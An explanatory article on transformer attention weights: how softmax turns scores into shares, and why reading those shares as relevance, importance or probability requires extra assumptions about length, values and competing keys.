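# Reading attention weights as proportions of a head's attention to earlier tokens

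## What does an attention head compute?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies most of today's language models. It copies information from one place in a text to another. To do this, it assigns each place it can draw on an attention weight between 0 and 1, and in the standard design these weights add up to one. Researchers who study the insides of language models therefore describe the weights as percentages, saying for example that a head "puts 60% of its attention" on some earlier word. This description is convenient and often correct, but it can also suggest conclusions about relevance, influence and meaning that may not follow. Judging those conclusions requires knowing where the weights come from and what the head does with them.

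*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. One half of the model processed the source sentence, and the other half produced the translation. Language models such as the GPT series keep only the second half, the decoder, which produces text one token at a time.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776". Each token occupies a position in the sequence. The same token can appear at many positions, and a head's weights belong to positions rather than words.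 Many models also mark the beginning of the sequence with a special token, BOS.

At every position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training. Each layer in turn computes something from the vectors and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into probabilities for the next token.

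A typical layer consists of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, also known as a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). As Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, MLPs process information within a position, and attention moves it between positions. Without attention, a model at the word "Ben" could use only that word to predict the next one.

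GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of models, displays more than 36,000 heads from 37 models. The heads in a layer work in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues originally described a layer's output as all the heads' results joined end to end and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut that matrix into slices, one per head, and get exactly the same answer by letting each head add its own vector to the residual stream, so it makes sense to talk about the output of a single head.

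### From scores to weights

Take one head, and take the position whose residual stream it is about to update. This is the query position, i. Any position that the head can draw on is a key position, j. The head multiplies the residual stream at i by a learned matrix to get a short vector called the query, and multiplies the residual stream at each j by a different learned matrix to get a key. Queries and keys often have just 64 or 128 entries, so they retain only a small part of what the residual stream holds. The attention score compares the two:

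s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The letter d is the number of entries in a query. A score can be any number, positive or negative.

Dividing by √d is meant to keep dot products from getting larger as d increases. If the entries of queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, so its typical size would grow with √d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would push the next step of the calculation into a range where training barely changes the model. In their network d was 64, so they divided by 8.

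Training shapes the query and key matrices, and can make them give high scores to almost any relation between two words, not just similarity. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that gives high scores to something close to the opposite of similarity. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token gave more weight to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The vectors for a country and its cities pointed in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream, but the head's query and key matrices reversed the relation.

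The formula omits two details of real models. Most models rescale the residual stream before it reaches a head. Many also build position into the comparison between tokens. Under the common rotary scheme, as Kamath and colleagues note, the transformation depends on the tokens' positions, so a score can reflect distance as well as content. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) also omits both details from its formula for what a head adds to the residual stream.

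Before the scores become weights, the causal mask removes those for later positions, so each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask is needed because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a text at once. If the position of "met" could attend to the position after it, the model could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it. The program sets every masked score to minus infinity, which becomes a weight of exactly zero.

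The last step is softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii))

The denominator sums over every position k from 1 to i, including the query position. The result, a_ij, is the attention weight that position i gives to position j.

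### From weights to output

A head also computes what each key position has to offer. It multiplies the residual stream at j by a third learned matrix to get a short vector called the value, and by a fourth to bring that vector back to the full width of the residual stream. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, call the result a projected value vector. The projected value v_j is what position j would add to the residual stream at the query position if it received a weight of one. The head's output is the weighted sum:

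o_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_ii v_i

Textbook accounts usually mix the short values first and then apply the fourth matrix. The order makes no difference because matrix multiplication distributes over addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) merge the two matrices into one for the same reason in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Applying the fourth matrix first makes interpretation easier, because each position's part of the output is then a separate vector.

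### A worked example

In this example, the context is "BOS Anna met Ben" and the query position is "Ben". The numbers are invented, and a practical model's residual stream would have far more than two entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The head's scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| Key position | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Projected value | Weight × projected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 2 | 7.389 | 0.610 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.122, 0) |
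| Anna | 1 | 2.718 | 0.225 | (3, 0) | (0.674, 0) |
| met | 0 | 1.000 | 0.083 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.083) |
| Ben | 0 | 1.000 | 0.083 | (1, −1) | (0.083, −0.083) |
| Total | | 12.107 | 1 | | (0.634, 0) |

(The totals come from unrounded numbers, so the rounded entries can miss them by a thousandth.)

The third column adds up to 12.107. Dividing 7.389 by that total gives BOS its weight of 0.610, and the other weights follow in the same way. Notice that "met" and "Ben" have scores of zero and still get a little over 8% each: e to the power of zero is one, and softmax gives some weight to every position that the mask leaves open. Since the four weights share out a total of one, a researcher would say that the head puts 61% of its attention on BOS. (A large share for the first token is common in real models too.)

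The last column shows what each position contributes. In the first entry, BOS subtracts a little, "Anna" adds a good deal and "Ben" adds a little more, for a sum of 0.634. In the second entry, "met" and "Ben" cancel exactly. So the head adds (0.634, 0) to the residual stream at the position of "Ben". This calculation affects only that position, and the head runs a separate one for each of the other three.

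### Reading an attention pattern

Put the weights from all four calculations into a table, with one row for each query position and one column for each key position, and the result is the head's attention pattern for this text:

| Query position | BOS | Anna | met | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1 | masked | masked | masked |
| Anna | a_21 | a_22 | masked | masked |
| met | a_31 | a_32 | a_33 | masked |
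| Ben | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Each row shows how one token's attention is distributed. In the bottom row, 61% of the attention from "Ben" goes to BOS, 22.5% to "Anna", and about 8% each to "met" and to "Ben" itself. The symbols in the middle rows stand for weights that the example does not need. The weights in each row add up to one, but those in a column need not.

The usual phrase "earlier tokens" is slightly loose, because Vaswani and colleagues let each position attend to all positions "up to and including that position". The query position therefore always receives a share of its own attention, and some heads give it most of the weight. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found several heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small in which tokens attend to their own position.

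In the top row, the first position can attend only to itself, so softmax divides one exponential by itself and the weight is 1 whatever the score. This is true of every standard head on every text, so a weight of 100% in the top-left corner carries no information about the head.

The mask also prevents later words from changing earlier rows. If the text continued as "BOS Anna met Ben yesterday", the table would gain a row and a column, but the row for "Ben" would stay the same.

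Displays of real heads use the same layout or a similar one. Vig and Belinkov draw lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights. For one head in GPT-2 small, most of the lines run to the previous token. Luger and colleagues built an interactive version that shows the positions a token attends to when the user points at it. They used it to see that a single head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from "776" to "1", from "ability" to "interpret", and from a line break to an earlier line break. Such a picture suggests a rule but doesn't fully establish it. The attention from "776" to "1" seemed to be part of a behaviour that covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

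### Where a head reads, and what it writes

An attention head computes its weights from queries and keys, without using values. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions the head moves information from, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what information it moves and how it writes that information at the destination. Elhage and colleagues treat the separability of these two operations as the main fact about heads.

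In the example, changing the projected value of "Anna" from (3, 0) to (0, 3) doesn't change any scores, so the bottom row of the pattern stays exactly the same. But the head's output goes from (0.634, 0) to (−0.039, 0.674), which is almost perpendicular. Restoring that value and swapping the scores of "Anna" and "met" instead leaves the head with the original four vectors to mix, but now 22.5% goes to "met" and 8% to "Anna", and the output becomes (0.208, 0.142).

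A head from Luger and colleagues shows the same split in a working model. In a piece of verse, the tokens of "gleam" attend to the line break after "dream", which ended an earlier line. The score is high largely because the query carries information about the vowel sound at the end of the current line, and the key carries information that this line break followed a similar sound. The head uses rhyme to locate the line break, but its output is unrelated to rhyme. It copies the line break, making a line break more likely as the next token. Simpler heads write in the same way, but they look for an exact earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

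In a real model, one cannot always change one half without changing the other, because the key and the value at a position both come from the same residual stream. An edit to that stream may shift both the scores and the values. To study the second half by itself, Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice, first to record the attention patterns and then with those patterns held fixed. In the simplified models they study, which have no MLPs, the attention weights are the only source of nonlinearity, so the second run is linear in the input tokens.

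## In what sense are the weights proportions?

Attention weights are proportions in the strict sense, because each is a part of a fixed whole. When a researcher says that "Ben" puts 61% of its attention on BOS, the whole is the total weight of one that the head distributes at that query position. The researcher can say this without a theory of what the head is for.

Because the weights are parts of one whole, a researcher can add them up. "Anna" and "Ben" together get 30.7%, so the head puts 30.7% of its attention on names. Likewise, if the tokenizer has split a word, the word's share is the sum of its pieces' shares. Scores don't work this way. Adding the scores of "Anna" and "Ben", which are 1 and 0, doesn't give a score for the two together.

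The weights are not proportions of the head's computation, because a standard head computes a key, a score and a value for every visible position before it mixes the values. A position with a weight of 0.01 therefore takes as much computation as one with a weight of 0.9.

### A weighted average of the projected values

The head's output is a weighted average of the projected values, called a convex combination in mathematics, because the weights are non-negative and add up to one. The output therefore always lies among those values. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) describes this as interpolation rather than extrapolation.

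The four projected values from the example are points in the plane: (−0.2, 0) for BOS, (3, 0) for "Anna", (0, 1) for "met" and (1, −1) for "Ben". Their convex hull is the region that a rubber band stretched around them would enclose, and the output, (0.634, 0), lies within it. Other scores would move the output, but as long as the values don't change, its first entry must stay between −0.2 and 3 and its second between −1 and 1.

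*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves that a head can reach every point in the hull if, for every possible list of scores, some query produces that list, give or take a constant added to every score. A query with 64 entries can control at most 64 independent directions in the list of scores, and the constant supplies one more, so a head of that size cannot meet this condition for more than 65 positions. Beyond that length, the head cannot reach some mixtures of the values. Even in a short text, it can usually only approach the edge of the hull, because softmax never gives a visible position a weight of exactly zero.

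Because the weights sum to one, the attention pattern affects only the part of the head's output that comes from differences between the projected values. Suppose that all the projected values contain a common vector c. The head multiplies c by each weight and adds the results, so c enters the output exactly once, whatever the pattern.

*Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) conjectures that confining a head's output to the hull makes a network less flexible in training, and reports that networks without this constraint were less sensitive to training settings. But the constraint applies only to individual heads. A layer adds up several of these averages, and the sum can land well outside the hull of any one head. The MLPs then transform the result nonlinearly. *Settling* (2026) therefore warns against extending the property from a single head to a complete transformer.

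### Coefficient, probability or importance

The word "share" can mean a mixing coefficient, a probability or a measure of importance. The first reading is literally true, because the head multiplies the projected value of "Anna" by 0.225. The other two readings are older than the transformer.

In statistical machine translation, the dominant approach from about 1993 to 2014, matching the words of two sentences was a separate step. Programs used pairs of translated sentences to estimate the probability that a given source word aligned with a given target word, according to the university course notes *Attention*. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, moved this step inside a neural network. Their model stored one vector, an "annotation", for each source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored all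 the annotations, turned the scores into weights with softmax and took the weighted sum of the annotations. They suggested thinking of a weight as the probability that the new word was a translation of a particular source word, which makes the weighted sum an "expected annotation".

An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a program picked one of the four positions in the example at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, it would pick BOS 61% of the time and return (−0.2, 0), pick "Anna" 22.5% of the time and return (3, 0), and so on. Over many picks, the average would approach (0.634, 0), which is the head's actual output. The head computes this average directly instead of picking a position, and no single pick could return (0.634, 0). Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out that their model computed a "soft" alignment directly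 instead of treating alignment as a latent variable, meaning a hidden fact that the model has to infer. This allowed them to train the weights together with the rest of the model.

One of their translations shows how weight can be divided between words without indicating uncertainty. The model rendered "the man" as "l'homme". The choice between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" for "the" depends on the noun that follows, and Bahdanau and colleagues credited the soft alignment with letting the model look at both "the" and "man" when it produced "l'". If the weights measured uncertainty about which word was the true source, a better-informed model would settle on one of them. Doing so here would make the translation worse, because the model needs both words.

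A language model also uses softmax in its last step, where it produces probabilities. Programs sample the next token from these probabilities, and training compares them with the token that actually came next. Standard training doesn't compare attention weights with correct answers, so a weight of 0.9 doesn't mean the head is 90% confident of anything.

The weights can still be interpreted as probabilities in a hypothetical random choice. If we add independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape, to every score and select the position with the highest total, the probability of selecting a given position is exactly its softmax weight (Gao and Pavel, 2017, *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*).

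*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) interprets the weights as Bayesian degrees of belief after seeing some evidence. It assumes that one visible position is the "source" of the query, and that the query is a noisy copy of that position's key. The probability that position j is the source, given the query, then equals the standard attention weight if every position was equally likely to be the source beforehand, all keys have the same length, and the noise has the right variance. If the keys differ in length, the equality still holds when the prior probabilities are chosen to cancel out the differences. Such a prior exists for any finite set of keys, so the result is general, but we can learn little from it about any particular head because it would hold just as well for a head with random weights.

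In the next paragraph of the 2014 paper, Bahdanau and colleagues also interpret the weights as importance. They write that a weight reflects how important an annotation is in deciding the network's next state and generating the next word, and they read their charts of weights as showing which source positions the model "considered more important". This is a claim about how a position affects the rest of the computation, and it doesn't follow from the weighted average. It was still a natural guess for their model, where a single weighted sum fed directly into each predicted word. In a transformer, many heads and MLPs contribute to each prediction.

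The language of spending was in use by 2019, when Vig and Belinkov defined a weight as the attention that one token "pays" to another. The word fits because each row of weights has a fixed total. They also extended the idea from a single row to a whole collection of texts. To find the proportion of a head's attention that goes to nouns, they added up the weights on nouns, over every query position in every sentence, and divided by the sum of all the weights. One head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small gave nouns 43%, compared with a mean of 21% over all heads. They excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, so the 43% is a share of the remaining attention.

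### What softmax keeps and what it loses

Much of the trouble with reading a share as a degree of match comes from softmax itself. The formulas below drop the index i, because they all concern a single query position. Divide one weight by another, and the denominator that they have in common cancels:

a_j / a_k = exp(s_j) / exp(s_k) = exp(s_j − s_k)

The ratio of two shares therefore depends only on their two scores. "Anna" scores one point more than "met", so it gets e (about 2.72) times as much weight, regardless of the score of BOS. With a lead of 0.69 it would get twice as much weight as "met", and with a lead of 2.3 it would get ten times as much. A single share, however, depends on every score in the row, because its denominator includes them all.

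Adding 5 to all four scores makes them 7, 6, 5 and 5. This multiplies every exponential, and their total, by about 148, so the weights don't change. Scores of −98, −99, −100 and −100 would also produce the same weights because, as Gao and Pavel note, adding any constant to every score leaves the result of softmax unchanged. The 61% weight on BOS therefore shows only that its key scored higher than the other keys, and it would be the same whether all four keys fit the query well or none did.

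Several proposals for redesigning attention start from this point. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) observes that a head cannot lower all its weights at once, even when no token deserves much attention. Nakanishi (2026), in *Screening Is Enough*, calls a measure of relevance "absolute" only if, among other things, it doesn't depend on the competing keys and can be zero for every key, two conditions that a softmax share doesn't meet.

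Softmax discards one number for each row, the logarithm of the denominator. In the example this is the logarithm of 12.107, or 2.494. Adding it to the logarithm of a weight recovers the score. For the weight of 0.610, the logarithm is −0.494, and adding 2.494 gives the score of 2. But the recovered scores wouldn't show whether BOS was a good match either. Adding the same vector to every key would shift all the scores in a row by the same amount and leave the head's behavior unchanged. Training therefore does little to fix the overall level of the scores, and there is no natural zero to measure a match from.

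Multiplying all the scores by the same number changes the weights. If the scores double from 2, 1, 0 and 0 to 4, 2, 0 and 0, the weight on BOS rises from 0.610 to 0.853, although the ranking stays the same. Doubling the scores squares the ratio between any two weights, so BOS now gets 7.39 times as much weight as "Anna" instead of 2.72 times. A query vector that pointed in the same direction but was twice as long would have this effect. According to Gao and Pavel, the weights become equal as the multiplier shrinks towards zero, and the highest score gets all the weight as the multiplier grows without limit, provided that no other score ties with it. Two heads could therefore rank the keys in the same order while one gives the top key 61% of its weight and the other gives it 85%.

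The table collects these changes, along with two that the next part explains.

| Change to the example | Scores | BOS | Anna | met | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Add 5 to every score | 7, 6, 5, 5 | 0.610 | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Double every score | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 0.853 | 0.115 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Raise only the score of BOS by 1 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.810 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
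| Remove BOS | –, 1, 0, 0 | – | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |

### Competition between keys

Because the total is fixed, one position can gain only what others lose. Derivatives make this precise, since they measure how fast a weight changes as a score changes. Differentiating the softmax formula gives one result for a position's own score and another for the score of any other position k:

∂a_j / ∂s_j = a_j (1 − a_j)

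∂a_j / ∂s_k = −a_j a_k

The derivative of j's share with respect to a competitor's score is always negative, so any rise in that score reduces j's share. For "Anna" and BOS, the derivative is −0.225 × 0.610, or about −0.137. If the score of BOS rises by 0.1, the share of "Anna" falls by about 0.014. If it rises by 1, as in the fourth row of the table, the share of "Anna" falls from 0.225 to 0.110, although its key, score and projected value are unchanged. A researcher who saw only the two shares might conclude that "Anna" had become half as relevant to the head, when only the score of BOS had changed.

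How much a better match raises a position's share depends on the share it starts with. The effect of a small increase in score is largest when the share is 50% and shrinks towards zero as the share approaches 0% or 100%. Adding one point to the score raises a share of 50% to 73%, but a share of 99% only to 99.6%.

Masking a token has the opposite effect. If the program masks BOS in this one head, the denominator falls from 12.107 to 4.718, and the share of "Anna" rises from 0.225 to 0.576. The shares of "met" and "Ben" grow by the same factor, so "Anna" still gets 2.72 times as much as "met". Deleting BOS from the text is a bigger change, because earlier layers would then produce different vectors at the other positions, and the scores could shift. With BOS unmasked, a second "Anna" with the same score of 1 would leave each "Anna" with a share of 0.183 and lower the share of BOS to below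 one half.

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can use this competition to follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A's keys higher than B's. Suppose that A scores 8, B scores 4 and twenty other positions score 0. With A in the text, A gets 97.6% of the attention and B gets 1.8%. Without A, B gets 73.2%, though its own score is still 4. The head has no separate component that checks whether A is present. B's share rises because A's term is no longer in the denominator.

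In May 2026, Luger and colleagues listed how often heads in real models work this way as an open question. They had so far studied one query and one key at a time, which cannot reveal any logic that depends on the other keys. Masking A and measuring B's share is the obvious experiment, but a rise in B's share is not enough evidence, because the remaining weights must still sum to one and so every remaining position's share rises. Evidence for a real order of priority would have to show that, across many different texts, B outscores the other remaining positions and so takes most of the freed attention whenever A is missing.

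### What the stronger readings assume

"The head puts 22.5% of its attention on 'Anna'" is true as it stands. Turning it into a claim about relevance, influence or meaning requires some or all of these assumptions:

- The contexts are comparable. Among four positions, 22.5% is slightly less than an equal share, but among 5,000 it would be more than a thousand times an equal share. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) reports average weights of around one in ten thousand for a context of about that length, and advises reading them against the size of an equal share.
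- The projected values are similar. In the example BOS has by far the largest share, yet "Anna" moves the output more than five times as far, because its projected value is much longer. Nakanishi rescales all values to the same length in a new design, so that differences in length no longer directly affect how much each position contributes.
- The head has no default destination. Vig and Belinkov suspected that tokens in GPT-2 small attend to the first token when they find nothing relevant elsewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a small one-head model, trained on a task that depends on a trigger token, that puts nearly all its weight on the first position at every position without the trigger. A large share can therefore mean that the head has nothing to do.
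- The position stands for its word. This was already doubtful in 2014: each annotation in the model of Bahdanau and colleagues held information about the whole source sentence, with an emphasis on the words nearby. In a transformer, earlier layers may have copied information about "Anna" to the position of "met", and a later head can pick it up there while giving "Anna" itself almost no weight.
- Later layers use the output. Another head may add a vector that cancels it, or the later layers may barely respond to it, and then even a share of 100% makes no difference to the next token.

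## Can shares be compared and averaged across positions, texts and heads?

A query at position i can attend to i positions, so an even split would give each of them 1/i. A share of 0.1 is half the even split at position 5, but a hundred times the even split at position 1,000. If a head's scores were random, with the same distribution for every key, each position would also get 1/i on average. We therefore learn little about a head's preferences from a share unless we know the query's position.

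Multiplying a share by i compares it with this baseline. In the running example "Ben" is at position 4, so BOS gets 2.44 times the even split, and "Anna", with 22.5%, gets 0.90 times. But the product can't exceed i, so no key at position 4 could reach the hundredfold ratio that is possible at position 1,000. Converting the share back into a difference between scores removes this ceiling:

lead = ln(a / (1 − a)) + ln(i − 1)

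A key's lead is its score minus a typical competitor's score, defined as the log of the average of the competitors' exponentiated scores. A share of 0.1 corresponds to a lead of −0.81 at position 5 and 4.71 at position 1,000. In the example, BOS has a lead of 1.55.

### Why shares shrink as contexts grow

Suppose one key scores 5 points higher than the others, which are all tied. With n visible positions, its share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1). The numerator stays at about 148 while the denominator grows with every added position, so the share falls.

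| Visible positions | Share of a key that leads by 5 | Multiple of the even split | Lead needed for a share of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.943 | 9.4 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 129 | 6.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 148 | 11.51 |

The last column is ln(n − 1), so a key needs about 2.3 more points of lead to keep the same share each time the length grows tenfold. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, illustrates the decline in share with the same lead of 5 and calls it attention fading. As the length grows, the key's share falls but its multiple of the even split rises. The share multiplies the projected value, so at 100,000 positions this key contributes very little to the mixture. The multiple, which is high at that length, is better evidence of how strongly the key's score stood out from the rest.

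Could a head escape the decline by giving its favourite key ever higher scores? Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that under fairly general conditions it can't. Suppose that every score lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, and call the difference δ. The numerator of a share is then at most e^M, and the denominator is a sum of n terms that are each at least e^m. Swapping the roles of m and M gives a lower limit as well:

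e^(−δ) / n ≤ a ≤ e^δ / n

Every share is therefore within a factor of e^δ of the even split. If δ stays fixed as n grows, all the shares approach zero.

The rest of the proof shows that δ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the length of the text. A vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer all lie in a bounded region. An MLP is continuous, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another one. An attention head takes weighted averages, which stay within the convex hull of the vectors it averages. After any number of layers, the queries and keys therefore lie in regions whose size doesn't depend on length, and their dot products have a maximum and a minimum. So for any threshold, however small, there is a length beyond which no position's share exceeds it. The theorem covers heads that attend to the whole context, not those restricted to a window.

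This result doesn't give the length at which dispersion becomes serious, because that depends on the spread δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ on a code file of about 4,000 tokens in Google's Gemma 2B and 7B models. In Gemma 2B, it averaged 5.69 across heads. With that spread and 4,000 positions, no key can get more than about 7% of the attention, even if every other key has the lowest score in the range. But the largest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.74. The theorem sets no practical limit for that head, because one key could get half of the attention even among 165 trillion positions.

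They also trained a small model with a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 89.7% at 128, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. The head's attention was sharply concentrated on the largest item in small sets but spread out over the others as the sets grew, so examining only sets of 16 would not have revealed the problem.

### Rescaling the scores with length

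The required lead grows like the logarithm of n, so one remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows at the same rate. Nakanishi uses s ln n, where each head learns its own s. With s at 0.43, the key that leads by 5 gets 94% of the attention among 10 positions and 99.96% among 1,000, so its share rises with length instead of falling. As n grows, the share of a key that leads the runner-up by more than 1/s approaches 100%, but if all the scores lie within 1/s of each other, even the largest share approaches zero.

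Nakanishi chose the logarithm after letting a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for each context length up to 1,024. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve plus a constant. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the logarithm from theory. In the simplest version of its model, every token has a similarity of 1 to itself and of ρ to each other token, and the multiplier is γ ln n. As the text grows, the weights become nearly uniform if γ is below 1/(1 − ρ), and each token attends only to itself if γ is above that threshold. Attention can be selective and still move information only if γ is near the threshold.

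Other work gives different rates. The context-extension method YaRN effectively multiplies scores by the square of the logarithm, according to Chen and colleagues. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) derives a factor that grows like the square root of the logarithm. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by showing that the right rate depends on how many competitors lie close to the top score. For each gap t, they count the positions whose scores lie within t of the highest, including the highest itself. Calling this count N(t), they define

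Λ = the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all gaps t > 0

A multiplier far below Λ leaves the top two weights nearly equal, and one far above it puts almost all the weight on a single position. If all the other scores are below the top score by the same gap Δ, then Λ is ln n / Δ, which agrees with the rule that the lead must grow like ln n. If more scores move close to the top score as the text grows, the multiplier has to grow faster than ln n.

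Hayase and Karakida tested on two models whether the multiplier should grow like the logarithm. On texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best when the multiplier grew roughly like the logarithm to the power of 2 to 2.5. They also repeated Nakanishi's experiment on a GPT model with 124 million parameters, where a power of 0.4 or 0.5 best fitted the learned multipliers. This doesn't strictly contradict Nakanishi's result, because they fitted their curve without an additive constant. Still, the results from the two models make it doubtful that one growth rate suits every network.

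Comparing shares across lengths therefore requires knowing whether the model rescales its scores. In an ordinary model, a share of one half requires a much larger score lead at position 10,000 than at position 100. In a model with Nakanishi's multiplier, the original scores could have the same lead at both positions, because ln 10,000 is twice ln 100 and the multiplier doubles accordingly.

### How many positions does a head attend to?

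Researchers often summarise a whole row of weights by its entropy, which measures how evenly the head spreads its attention:

H = −(a_1 ln a_1 + a_2 ln a_2 + … + a_n ln a_n)

Entropy is zero when one position has all the weight and ln n when the weight is split evenly over n positions. Its exponential, e^H, is easier to interpret because it is a count of positions. It equals 10 for an even split over 10 positions, however many other positions get no weight. In the running example the entropy is 1.05, so "Ben" attends to an effective 2.85 positions out of 4.

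Entropy tends to grow along a text even if the head treats every position the same way. *AhaKV* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected entropy for scores that follow a normal distribution. With a variance of 1, the formula gives ln i − ½ at position i, which makes the effective number about 61% of the visible positions. The effective number is therefore about 61 at position 100 and 6,100 at position 10,000, although the head is no less selective at the later position.

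The usual correction is to divide the entropy by its maximum, ln n, where n is the number of visible positions. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that this gives ln k / ln n for a head that splits its attention evenly over k positions. For a head that always picks 10 positions, the result is 0.5 with 100 positions visible and 0.25 with 10,000. The head is only ignoring more text, but the lower value makes it look more focused. The raw entropy suits a head that picks a fixed number of positions, and the lead or the corrected entropy suits one that picks a fixed fraction, so choosing a measure requires some idea of what the head does.

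*Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) reports that a model's attention entropy rose significantly when the text was longer than the pre-training window. Some rise is expected from length alone, so showing that the model had also lost focus would require comparing the rise with the growth of ln n.

The effective number can also misrepresent how a head spreads its attention. If a head gives half its attention to one position and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 others, the effective number is 63. Another common measure, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 4 for the same row, and a reader couldn't infer from either number that the row has one dominant position and a long tail.

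Repetition causes a related problem. Suppose again that a key leads by 5 among 1,000 positions and gets 12.9%. If the text contains ten copies of that key, all with the same score, each gets only 6.0%, but together they get 60%. A display that colours each token by its largest single share would show attention to the repeated word falling by about half, although the word's total share has more than quadrupled. In texts that repeat a name or phrase, one should add up the copies' shares before comparing them.

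### Averaging down the columns

If we average each column of the attention pattern to find which positions a head prefers, the causal mask biases the average towards early positions. A head with no preferences splits its attention evenly in every row, so its rows for a four-token text are (1), (½, ½), (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

| Key position | Column sum | Mean over all four rows | Mean over rows that can see it | Mean of weight × i over those rows |
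|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.083 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.083 | 0.271 | 0.361 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.583 | 0.146 | 0.292 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 1 |

The ordinary mean makes the head seem to favour the first token over the last by more than eight to one. Dividing each column sum by the number of rows in which that position is available reduces this to about two to one. The remaining bias comes from the early rows, where the total is divided among fewer positions. Multiplying each weight by i before averaging removes the bias completely in this case, but it lets a few large shares late in a text strongly influence the result.

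Engineers encountered this bias when trying to save memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache becomes very large for long texts, so some methods remove positions that seem unimportant. *H2O* (2023) reports that keeping only the most recent positions and those with the largest column sums greatly reduced the cache without degrading the output of Meta's OPT-30B model.

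He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZipCache*, identified both causes of the bias in the table. They gave LLaMA3-8B a mathematics prompt that ended with the question to answer, and the column sums ranked the question's tokens as unimportant. They replaced each position's sum with the mean over the rows where that position is not masked, which ranked those tokens much higher. They write that the mean mitigates the influence of the early rows, and the table shows that some of that influence remains.

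Gu and colleagues proved that the column sums must decline on average if all the keys in a row have the same expected weight. Neighbouring columns j and j + 1 then have equal expected weights in every row that includes both. Column j also includes row j, so its expected sum is larger by position j's average weight on itself, which is 1/j. (The table's sums fall by 1, ½ and ⅓.) In one head of LLaMA2 on a text of 3,600 tokens, they found that the *H2O* rule mostly discarded positions after 1,500.

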